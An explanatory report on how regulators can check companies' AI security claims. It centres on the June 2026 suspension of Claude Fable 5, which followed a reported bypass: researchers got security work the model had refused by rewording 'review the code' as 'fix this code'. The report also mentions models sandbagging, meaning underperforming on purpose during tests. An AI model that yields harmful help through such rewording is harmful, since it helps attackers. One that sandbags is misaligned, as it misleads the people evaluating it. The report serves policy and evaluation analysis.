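# Independent Checking of Companies' Claims About AI Security Risks

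## Kinds of security claims about AI models, and who checks them

Independent checking of AI security claims means having people with no stake in the outcome verify what companies tell regulators about the dangers of AI models. A regulator here is any public body with the power to restrict a model's release or use. Regulators depend on companies for much of what they know. The company that built a model, its developer, has information that outsiders lack. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the training data, the safety problems that arose during development and the model's results on internal tests. Other companies, such as rivals and investors, also report on models. Like the developer, they gain or lose by what the regulator concludes. Their accounts may well be accurate, but a regulator usually cannot tell that from the account alone.

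### Safeguards, classifiers and jailbreaks

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from using a model for harm. Developers usually combine several. They train the model to refuse some requests, restrict who gets access, and search past usage for signs of misuse. They also use safety classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller AI systems that scan requests and answers and block those they rate as dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Jailbreaks can be simple. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense could defeat a model's safety training.

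Cybersecurity is a hard area for safeguards because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". This could come from a programmer who wants to fix a product before anyone attacks it, or from an intruder who has a copy of someone else's code and is looking for a way in. Requests like this are "dual use", and a classifier can infer very little about the user's intent from the wording alone.

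Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trains its classifiers to sort cybersecurity requests into four groups. Prohibited uses include building ransomware. High-risk dual use covers work such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), which professionals do in authorized tests but criminals also do. Low-risk dual use covers mainly defensive work, and benign use covers tasks such as debugging and installing patches. A request to find vulnerabilities counts as high-risk dual use if other widely available models cannot easily find the flaws, and as low-risk dual use if other tools already find them.

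No classifier sorts such requests perfectly, so developers choose which mistakes they would rather make. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin", which means that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. A wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more harmless ones, which are called false positives. Some jailbreaks only reach into this margin and obtain an answer that the developer was withholding out of caution. Others obtain one specific harmful behavior, and a universal jailbreak opens up a whole class of them. Anthropic has an obvious interest in calling jailbreaks of its own model minor, and it does call them that, but distinguishing between these kinds of jailbreak is still useful to anyone reading a report of one.

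### Ability, bypass and repair

Reports about dangerous models often fail to distinguish three kinds of claims. An ability claim is that a model has a dangerous ability, such as finding flaws that other tools miss in the vulnerability example. A bypass claim is that someone can get around the model's safeguards, for example by using a certain wording to make it write an exploit that its classifier should have blocked. Both are risk findings, meaning claims that a model can do something dangerous or that someone can make it do so. A mitigation claim is that a safeguard prevents a given harm. For example, the developer might state that a new classifier stops that wording.

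None of these claims implies another. A model can have an ability even if nobody has managed to get past the safeguards on it. A jailbreak can produce an answer that older models give without one. A fix can block one wording of a prompt while a close paraphrase still works.

To establish that a model has an ability, testers need access to it with its safeguards off, because a refusal hides what the model can do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside testers in cybersecurity and biology versions of its models with and without these safeguards. Testers also need to run the same task on other models and tools, as a baseline, to see what the tested model adds. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became notorious in December 2021. A model that could find the flaw at that time would have given attackers a large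 advantage, since Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it then. The same ability gives attackers no advantage today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Showing that a model lacks an ability is harder than showing that it has one. One well-documented success proves that a model can do something, but repeated failures may only mean that the testers prompted it badly. Models can also underperform during tests, which is known as sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have observed this in experiments.

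Testing a bypass claim requires the opposite set-up, with every safeguard switched on as in the public product. The evidence consists of the exact prompts, the model version, the number of attempts and successes, and the answers, so that an expert can judge whether the answers would help an attacker. An ordinary safety score can't replace this evidence, because two systems with similar scores can differ substantially in how easily an attacker gets past their safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a standard test for resistance to jailbreaks, starts with unmodified harmful requests to set a reference level and treats behavior under attack as a separate property.

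Mitigation claims are the hardest to check, because they concern attacks that nobody has tried yet. Repeating the original jailbreak shows only whether that jailbreak still works. Testers also need to try variants, count the false positives that the repair has added, and test again later, when new techniques are in circulation. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) calls for a red team (the people who play the attackers) with at least the means that the expected attackers would have. In its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, recommends that developers first state what the safeguard must prevent and which attackers they have in mind; otherwise, the claim that the safeguard works has no definite meaning.

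Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) separate descriptive claims from normative ones in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. "Our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts" on a named test describes a measurement, while "The risk is adequately mitigated" is a judgment that also needs a standard of adequacy. Even the measurement is often hard to check. To verify a refusal rate, an outsider would need the prompts, the scoring rules and the model version, and Vishwarupe and colleagues find that developers typically withhold the prompts. They call the overall pattern, in which the claims with the largest consequences are the hardest to reproduce, an "evidential inversion". They make the case strongly because they are writing a position paper for stricter publication rules, but the pattern is a real problem for regulators, who mostly have to act on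 normative claims.

### Who makes the claims

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between access and independence in checking these claims. A company's own staff have the access they need to assess a model but also have a conflict of interest. Outsiders may be free of that conflict but often lack the access. The table sets out the usual positions.

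| Who | Typical claim | What they can see | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The safeguards work, or the repair does | Almost everything, including internal test results and the model without safeguards | Freedom to sell the model, with less delay and cost |
| Rival | A competitor's model is dangerous or easy to bypass | The public product, plus models of their own for comparison | Restrictions on a competitor |
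| Customer | A safeguard fails, or it blocks legitimate work | Their own use of the product, sometimes a version with different safeguards | A model that suits their work |
| Outside researcher | Someone can bypass the safeguards; sometimes an ability claim | Usually the public product; a few get deeper access by contract | Reputation, and sometimes pay or continued access |
| Government tester | Any of the three | Often early access, by agreement with the developer | No sales, but their government may have aims of its own |

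These positions overlap. A cloud company can sell access to a developer's model, own shares in the developer and train competing models at the same time, which gives it conflicting interests.

An independent tester is a public or private body that tests a model and has no stake in the result. Outside researchers can do a good deal with public access alone. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI tried widely accessible jailbreaks on leading models, covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, and found that several models fell short of its minimal standard. Government testers tend to get more access. AISI has evaluated the cyber abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and has an agreement with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the US Commerce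 Department. According to Brundage and colleagues, pre-release tests by the two bodies have found problems that developers then fixed.

### Four levels of checking

The easiest check is to read the company's report and ask whether the evidence supports the conclusion. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this for one section of an Anthropic risk report. The section covered the danger of models automating research and development. METR published a review and later an updated one, which anticipated changes to the report. Sometimes reading is the only practical option. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it retrained a copy for dangerous tasks to see how bad the worst case might be. It then had outside assessors review its methods and results, on the grounds that few organizations beyond the large AI companies could repeat the experiment.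 A careful reader can catch a conclusion that goes beyond its evidence, but will find it much harder to notice a result that the company left out.

Reproduction means repeating a reported test to see whether the result holds. It exposes errors, exaggeration and lucky results, since a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors rerun a sample of a developer's internal tests to confirm that the developer ran them as described. Reproduction doesn't correct weaknesses in the original test's design. If a company tested its new classifier only against easy attacks, repeating the test exactly will produce the same misleadingly good result.

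Testers avoid that problem when they design their own test, but they then need more skill and usually more access. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its answer). METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post, so a tester that chooses its own questions may still not control what the public learns.

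An audit covers the company as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims. They would have auditors interview staff and trace how the company makes safety decisions. They argue that even an accurate test can mislead, because developers run many versions of their models at once and change them often. Swapping one classifier for another can also alter the risk without changing the underlying model. They grade audits by assurance level, meaning how much confidence an audit supports given what the auditor could see and verify. In January 2026, they wrote that audits meeting their full definition did not yet exist.

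More checking takes more time, and the right amount depends on the claim. Reproducing a reported jailbreak and comparing it with a baseline will often settle whether it works and whether it matters. The same check is rarely enough for a claim about a mitigation, because the mitigation may not stop attacks outside the original report. A claim about how a company behaves, such as that it reviews every change to its safeguards, calls for an audit.

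### Two situations for a regulator

A regulator may have to rely on one company's account of a rival's model. The reporting company sees the model mostly from outside and can benefit from causing alarm about it. Even if the company has found a real weakness, it may overstate how much that weakness helps an attacker. The regulator could then restrict a useful product over an ability that other models already offer.

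A regulator may also have to rely on a company's account of its own safeguards. The company knows more about them than anyone else and profits when the regulator is reassured. It can report a true figure for a narrow test and let the regulator assume that the figure holds for attacks in general, which could leave a dangerous model on the market.

Policymakers have little time in both situations. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can lock in measures that do not work, and waiting for firm evidence can leave the public exposed. The US government faced both situations within three weeks in June 2026. It restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after a jailbreak report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). It lifted the restrictions after Anthropic had trained a new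 classifier.

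## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline on June 12, 2026, three days after releasing it. The US Commerce Department had forbidden the company to give foreign nationals access, and Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals. A report from Amazon's researchers had prompted the order. They had got the model to do security work that it refused when they asked for it directly. Much of the public evidence about these events comes from unnamed officials and company insiders who spoke to reporters. They contradict each other on basic points, including whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem.

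### The release on June 9

Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos, a line of models that Anthropic had previously kept from general sale because of their skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The first Mythos model came out in April under Project Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the program began with 12 American technology and financial firms, including Amazon. The firms were to find and patch flaws in their own software before attackers found them.

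On June 9 Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners, and released Fable 5 to the public with what Anthropic calls the strongest safeguards it has ever applied to a model. Only those safeguards kept the public from using abilities that the company had described as too dangerous to release, so a report of a way around them was bound to worry officials.

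Anthropic and the administration disagree about whether the government had cleared the launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private organizations and the company's own teams had worked with it to test the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times about the release and that the government did not object. Anthropic goes further in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), saying it had explicit approval, while administration officials complain that it failed to "honor" a new executive order on cybersecurity. The order, dated June 2, asked developers to voluntarily submit advanced models to the government before releasing them widely. According to The Decoder's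 *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, Anthropic launched Fable 5 before the review process under that order was in place.

### What Amazon's researchers did

The fullest public description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security, a company that helps organizations handle reports of flaws in their software. She created the first bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) at Microsoft and the Pentagon and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. Anthropic privately gave her a copy of the report and asked for her opinion, which she published in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*.

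By her account, the researchers used open-source software with flaws already listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, as well as new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus (an older and less capable line of Claude models) to "review the code for security issues". Fable 5 refused, but it complied when the researchers asked the models to "fix this code". The researchers then turned the output, in several manual steps, into scripts that test whether the patches work.

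Kahn (2026) explains in *'Fix this code'* that the method could help an attacker because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. The repair shows where the code was weak. The test scripts are also dual use, because a script usually has to try to trigger the flaw to confirm that a patch works, much as an exploit does. Moussouris describes the scripts purely as tests. Anthropic later acknowledged that in one case the model had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which was not in its June 12 statement. Moussouris and Anthropic may well be describing the same output.

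Moussouris concludes that the researchers had not bypassed a safeguard. She argues that defenders find bugs, fix them and test the fixes every day, and that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at defense. Her conclusion is partly a judgment about policy, and she had a settled view before she read the report. She had served in the US expert group that spent years winning exemptions for defensive security work from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control agreement. Her description of the method is more useful to a regulator than her conclusion because it is specific enough for someone else to try. But her post omits much of what a tester would need, including the number of flaws that Fable 5 found, their severity, and how often the second prompt worked.

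Amazon apparently saw the same result differently. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon's researchers documented a jailbreak that let users bypass the safeguards and get information useful in a cyberattack. Sources told Axios that the report showed how to reach parts of Mythos that pose a threat to national security. Both descriptions fit Moussouris's account of the prompts. The dispute was mainly over how much such help adds to what an attacker can already do.

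### Amazon's contact with officials on June 11

Amazon told Anthropic about the finding first, according to Herrera and Nolan. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a previously scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos, and Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. Two sources familiar with Amazon say he also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all leading models.

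Cai and Haslett (2026), in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, a report for Politico, give a different version, in which a person familiar with Amazon's discussions said the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Both versions could be true if the request came up during the calls. However, Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, wrote that it was unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 at the government's request or on its own initiative. This affects how to read Amazon's report, because a government that commissions a test can ask for particular comparisons and records, while an unsolicited warning covers only what the sender chose to measure.

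Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied the request. Its spokesperson said that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that the company does not share the details of such discussions.

A ban on Fable 5 would hurt Amazon as a shareholder, supplier and distributor. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, by Herrera and Nolan's count. Anthropic trains and runs its models partly on Amazon's chips, and Amazon's cloud service sells access to those models. But Amazon also develops its own AI models, and that business could benefit if a competitor's best product disappeared. As the operator of one of the world's largest clouds, Amazon also had reason to fear better-equipped attackers. These interests don't establish why Jassy raised the matter, and Herrera and Nolan say it is unclear whether he expected export controls to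 follow.

At least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios. A Reuters source, quoted in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), also said Jassy was one of several technology leaders who had raised concerns that week. These calls weaken the simplest criticism of the government, that it took one company's word. They would be much stronger evidence if the public knew who the companies were and what they had said. If each company had broken the safeguards itself, the calls would strongly support Amazon, but they would add little technical evidence if the companies had only heard about Amazon's result or disliked the release of a Mythos model. Some of the companies may also compete with Anthropic.

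### The 90-minute demand and the letter of June 12

By Friday morning Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and other officials were meeting to decide how to respond. They then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a "national security threat" without further details. The Decoder reports that the 90 minutes came after the formal order, but a person close to Anthropic gave Cai and Haslett much the same account as Axios's source.

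A senior White House official told Cai and Haslett, "Export controls were a last resort after begging them for hours." The person close to Anthropic denied that officials had begged or offered to work together. Herrera and Nolan report that the government demanded that Anthropic either fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. This was only slightly more flexible than an order to withdraw them, because the limit was 90 minutes and the fix that the government eventually accepted took more than two weeks.

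Amodei spoke to senior officials in three calls. He argued that the bypass was specific and did not carry the same risk as a broader jailbreak. He asked for more time and information and did not commit to withdrawing the model. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required the company to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Amodei called Lutnick that night after realizing the company would have to take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). By about 10 p.m. users had lost access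 to Fable 5.

The type of order helps explain how this could happen within a day. Harvard Law Review identifies the letter as an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department's export office can use to tell a single company, confidentially and in writing, that it now needs a license. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs that office, told a House committee in July that the controls had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Whether the law allowed such an order is disputed. Export-control experts told Freifeld and Shepardson, in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, that the regulations do not control remote access, which is how users normally reach AI models. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) calls a worldwide license requirement on these grounds unprecedented and reports that an Anthropic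 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

### The government's reasons

In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Freifeld and Shepardson. A Bloomberg report on the letter, carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), says he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. The two reports are consistent, because Lutnick named the kind of danger that the export rules cover but did not explain why Fable 5 posed it. Six days later, members of Congress asked for that factual basis in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). On the day of the order, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

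According to a person familiar with the matter cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), the White House acted partly on suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not establish the group's identity, how it had gained access or how the White House knew. Anthropic's spokesperson told him that officials had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the export controls. Nolan writes in a summary of this reporting that the group had used Amazon's jailbreak, but the updated version of Albergotti's article does not include that claim.

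An earlier dispute makes the suspicion more understandable. The White House told Axios that it had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks before, after learning that the company had given access to Mythos to a foreign organization with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the organization was a global telecommunications company and that Anthropic had cut off its access without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on *The Washington Post*, describe it as a South Korean firm and one of about 50 organizations that Anthropic had added to a list of 111 already approved by the administration. Other news reports identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

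If access by China was a main reason for the order, Amazon's finding had limited bearing on it. The reported suspicion concerned Mythos, which selected organizations could use with fewer safeguards. Controlling the risk of such access depends on vetting customers and protecting accounts, and a better classifier on Fable 5 would do little to reduce it.

The administration's public case was mostly about Anthropic's attitude. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and been "overly confident", and that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the flaw or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated.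 An administration official also told Axios that Anthropic had released the model knowing that someone could jailbreak it.

These complaints rest on a reasonable argument. Anthropic had spent months warning that Mythos could do great damage in the wrong hands, and White House officials had heard Amodei compare the dangers of his company's technology to a nuclear bomb. One of them told Cai and Haslett that they were baffled he would not take the system down over a known weakness. A company that says a model is safe to sell only because of its safeguards should expect questions when someone gets past one of them. Anthropic also could not have known within hours that the technique would never lead to anything worse than what Amazon had shown.

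A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company did not refuse to resolve the issue, which is the central fact in dispute. Anthropic had also said at launch that some jailbreaks were inevitable, so the discovery of one did not contradict its promises. Its relations with the government were already bad for other reasons. In March, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Sacks said that this dispute played no part in the order. Complaints about Anthropic's attitude are not evidence of what a jailbreak can do.

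### Who had checked the finding by June 12

| Who | What they had reportedly done | What the public record lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Ran the original test on Fable 5, Mythos and Opus | The full prompts, the number of attempts and the success rate |
| Anthropic | Reviewed the report and found a similar level of ability in other public models | An outside check of that comparison |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Received Amazon's findings from the White House | Whether it ran any test, and what it concluded |
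| CAISI | Nothing on this finding | Any sign of a test before the order |
| Katie Moussouris | Read the report at Anthropic's request | A rerun of the test |
| AISI and other testers before the launch | Attacked Fable 5's safeguards in general | Any sign that they tried Amazon's method |

The NSA, the government's electronic intelligence agency, is the most important entry. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had "run" Amazon's findings past the agency and felt it had "proof". This could equally mean that NSA specialists repeated the test or that they read the report and found it plausible. According to Herrera and Nolan, *The Washington Post* reported that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls even before Anthropic released Fable 5. If so, the agency already wanted the restriction, which makes it a less than ideal judge of the evidence, whatever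 its technical skill.

After the models returned, a US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests "once it became apparent that the issue needed to be addressed". The official did not say which agency ran the tests, what the results were or when they took place. The tests might have taken place on the Friday morning or during the weeks of talks that followed. The public record does not show that CAISI, the NSA or any other agency reproduced Amazon's finding before the order.

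A quick attempt to reproduce the result should have been possible, since Fable 5 was on public sale until Friday night, the prompts were short, and Amazon had the test code. Government specialists may have tried without announcing it, as intelligence agencies rarely publish their work. But the officials who defended the order to reporters had a strong reason to mention a successful reproduction, and they used the word "proof" without offering a test that outsiders could examine.

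Moussouris was the nearest thing to an outside check. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. She told Matteo Wong of *The Atlantic*, in an interview quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic was not paying her. But Anthropic had chosen her and given her the paper, which could also have biased her review. In her published account, she describes reading the paper but does not mention running the prompts herself. Choosing her also did not help Anthropic in Washington, where the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios.

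It was also somewhat unclear at first which document people were discussing. On June 12 Anthropic said only that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order. Wong described the paper Moussouris had read as the White House's report, while other journalists described it as Amazon's. By June 30 Anthropic was attributing it to Amazon researchers without qualification.

### The security experts' open letter

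On Sunday, June 14, a group of cybersecurity professionals led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, asked Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the controls. Their open letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", soon had 126 signatures, according to SC Media. The signatories included Moussouris, at least 26 current and former heads of corporate security, and a former chief responsible AI officer of the NSA.

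The letter argued that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" at it. It said that Amazon's technique had only made the model review code for security, and that this was not an offensive ability. It also said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do similar work. Anyone can download and run Kimi, so American export controls cannot keep it from attackers. The letter concluded that the order mainly hurt defenders, who needed the best tools to repair old software before adversaries attacked it.

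They asked for rules based on scientific evidence, made through a democratic process, and enforced fairly and transparently, with restrictions that go no further than public safety requires. They did not object to regulation itself, and their position on this was close to Anthropic's. The company had said on June 12 that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

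Many of the signatories use AI models to look for flaws and know what the available ones can do, which gives their general claims weight. They were less able to judge Amazon's finding because, as Luta Security notes, Moussouris's colleagues had not read the paper when they signed and were relying on public descriptions of it. Many also worked for companies that wanted access to the models for their own defense.

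SC Media quotes two critics of the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who himself opposed the order, accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, a cofounder of an AI security startup, said the letter contradicted itself. He also pointed out that most defenders could not use Mythos, because Anthropic restricted it to Glasswing members. That objection is weaker for Fable 5, which anyone could use until the order.

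### From the talks to the lifting of the controls

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, and on Monday, June 15, they met officials at the Commerce Department. By Tuesday the talks had stalled, according to Herrera and Nolan. Two days later Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would restore access and include a joint method for judging which jailbreaks are dangerous.

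A US official told Axios that Anthropic's engineers had come to prove that the problem was already solved and that only fine-tuning remained. According to the official, CAISI and the NSA said the changes were not good enough, so Anthropic made more. This is the earliest point in the case where a source describes government specialists reaching a technical judgment and the company acting on it. The account comes from one unnamed official on one side of the dispute and includes no test results.

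On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first, to known users. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in a letter to the company. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1.

By then, Anthropic had given the government security commitments as well as a technical fix. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department acted after the company agreed to these commitments. Anthropic says it will give government partners expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, provide computing power for testing, and notify officials when it finds significant jailbreaks. Officials may have lifted the controls partly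 in exchange for these promises, so their decision is weak evidence about the quality of the fix.

### Anthropic's account of its tests and its new classifier

Anthropic published its own account of the technical work on June 30. The company had a stake in the conclusions, ran the comparisons itself and chose which results to report.

Anthropic says that GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7, its own Claude Opus 4.8 and many other weaker models found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report. Every model it tested also reproduced the report's one demonstrated exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model. Anthropic concludes that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos. If others can repeat these results, they support that conclusion for the flaws in the report, but not for harder targets that Amazon's researchers did not try.

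The company also trained a new safety classifier to target the behavior in the report, and says it blocks Amazon's specific technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the reported flaws anyway. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". This appears to conflict with the US official's statement that CAISI had found the first round of changes inadequate. Both statements could be accurate, since safeguards can be very strong by industry standards and still fall short of what the government asked for.

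Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so some programmers who ask Fable 5 to fix their code will now get an answer from a weaker model. Moussouris had predicted two weeks earlier that any attempt at a fix would weaken the model for defenders.

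## How much weight a report from an interested company deserves

Amazon reported the weakness in Fable 5, and Anthropic reported the repair. Both are interested parties, meaning they stand to gain or lose from what the regulator concludes. Their accounts may still be true, since companies often have selfish reasons to tell the truth.

The warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are an example of this. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies that keep their own models closed stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. Critics, including David Sacks, say this could amount to regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. But Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that a developer who has released a model's weights (the numbers that make up the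 trained model) can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. He is largely correct, and a regulator can confirm this without trusting him.

A test result is harder to judge than an argument because a regulator that hasn't seen the test has to rely partly on the company's word. The regulator therefore needs to ask how likely the company would have been to make the same report if the flaw were minor. If that is almost as likely as the company making the report about a serious flaw, the report adds little evidence that the flaw is serious, even if the company is sincere.

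### A worked example

Suppose a rival tells a regulator that a developer's new model has a severe flaw. The figures here are invented. Before the report, the regulator puts the chance of a severe flaw at 10% and assumes any other flaw is minor. The rival studies competing products closely, so it would have a 90% chance of reporting a severe flaw. It also benefits from alarm about a competitor, so it would have a 60% chance of reporting a minor flaw as severe.

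Suppose that, of 1,000 models in this situation, 100 have a severe flaw and 900 have only a minor one. The rival reports a severe flaw in 90 of the first group and 540 of the second. The regulator receives 630 reports, of which 90 are right, so a report raises the chance that a model has a severe flaw from 10% to about 14%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one step. The regulator starts with odds of 1 to 9 and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the flaw is severe divided by its probability if the flaw is minor. Here the ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so the new odds are 1 to 6. In *Good News and Bad News*, the economist Paul Milgrom (1981) calls a signal "neutral" if it is equally likely whatever the truth is. A rival that complained about every product would send neutral signals, even if some of its complaints were right.

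Now suppose an independent tester tries to reproduce the flaw. The test succeeds with probability 0.9 if the flaw is severe and 0.05 if it is minor, so a success has a likelihood ratio of 18. Even without the rival's report, a success would raise the probability that the flaw is severe from the original 10% to about 67%.

| What the regulator learns | Probability if the flaw is severe | Probability if it is minor | Chance of a severe flaw afterwards |
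|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 10% |
| The rival reports a severe flaw | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% |
| The rival stays silent | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3% |
| An independent reproduction succeeds | 0.9 | 0.05 | 67% |
| The rival reports and the reproduction succeeds | 0.81 | 0.03 | 75% |
| The rival reports and the reproduction fails | 0.09 | 0.57 | 2% |

Most of the evidence comes from the reproduction. Once it has succeeded, the rival's report adds only eight percentage points. If the reproduction fails, the regulator should be less worried than before the rival called. Silence from the rival is more informative than a report, but only if the rival has examined the model, because a company that complains so readily would probably have complained about a severe flaw.

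The 75% figure assumes that the rival and the tester make their mistakes independently. Suppose the tester borrows the rival's test code, which has a scoring error that makes minor flaws look severe. The reproduction might then succeed with probability 0.3 when the flaw the rival reported is minor. The report and the successful reproduction together would give a 33% probability that the flaw is severe.

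Extra reports have the same weakness. At least five companies besides Amazon called officials about Fable 5. In the invented example, if six companies each tested the model separately and reported a severe flaw, the chance that it has one would rise from 10% to 56%. If five of them had only heard about the sixth company's result, the chance would be 14%, the same as after one report.

Reports that hurt the company making them deserve more weight. For example, a company that would lose money if the model went off the market might have a 60% chance of reporting a severe flaw and a 5% chance of reporting a minor one. A report would then be 12 times as likely if the flaw were severe, which would raise a 10% prior probability of a severe flaw to 57%. It is hard to judge how much weight Amazon's report deserves on this basis because Amazon was both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor.

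No regulator will know these probabilities exactly. The most important one is the 0.6, since it measures how readily the rival raises false alarms. If it were 0.3, the report would raise the chance to 25%, and if it were 0.9, the report would not change the chance at all. A regulator can roughly estimate this probability from how many of the company's earlier warnings turned out to be right. Even a 14% chance may justify precautions if the possible harm is great enough, but it does not justify telling the public that the flaw is real.

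### When a developer vouches for its own safeguard

The same arithmetic applies to a developer that says its safeguard works. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a regulator gives a repaired safeguard a 50% chance of withstanding attackers who try new methods. There is a 95% chance that the developer will say the safeguard works if it does, and an 80% chance if it doesn't. The developer's announcement should then raise the regulator's estimate from 50% to about 54%.

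The figure could be 0.8 even if no one lies. A developer tests a repair against the attacks it knows about, and if the repair stops them, its engineers may honestly believe the problem is solved. They may also be under pressure to stop looking then, because the product cannot go back on sale until someone declares it fixed.

An outside red team's failure to break a safeguard is much stronger evidence that it is sound than the developer's announcement. If skilled attackers would fail with probability 0.8 against a sound safeguard and 0.2 against a weak one, their failure alone raises the chance that the safeguard is sound from 50% to 80%. Adding the developer's announcement raises it to 83%. A developer's admission that its safeguard is weak is also strong evidence, and in this example would lower the chance that it is sound from 50% to 20%.

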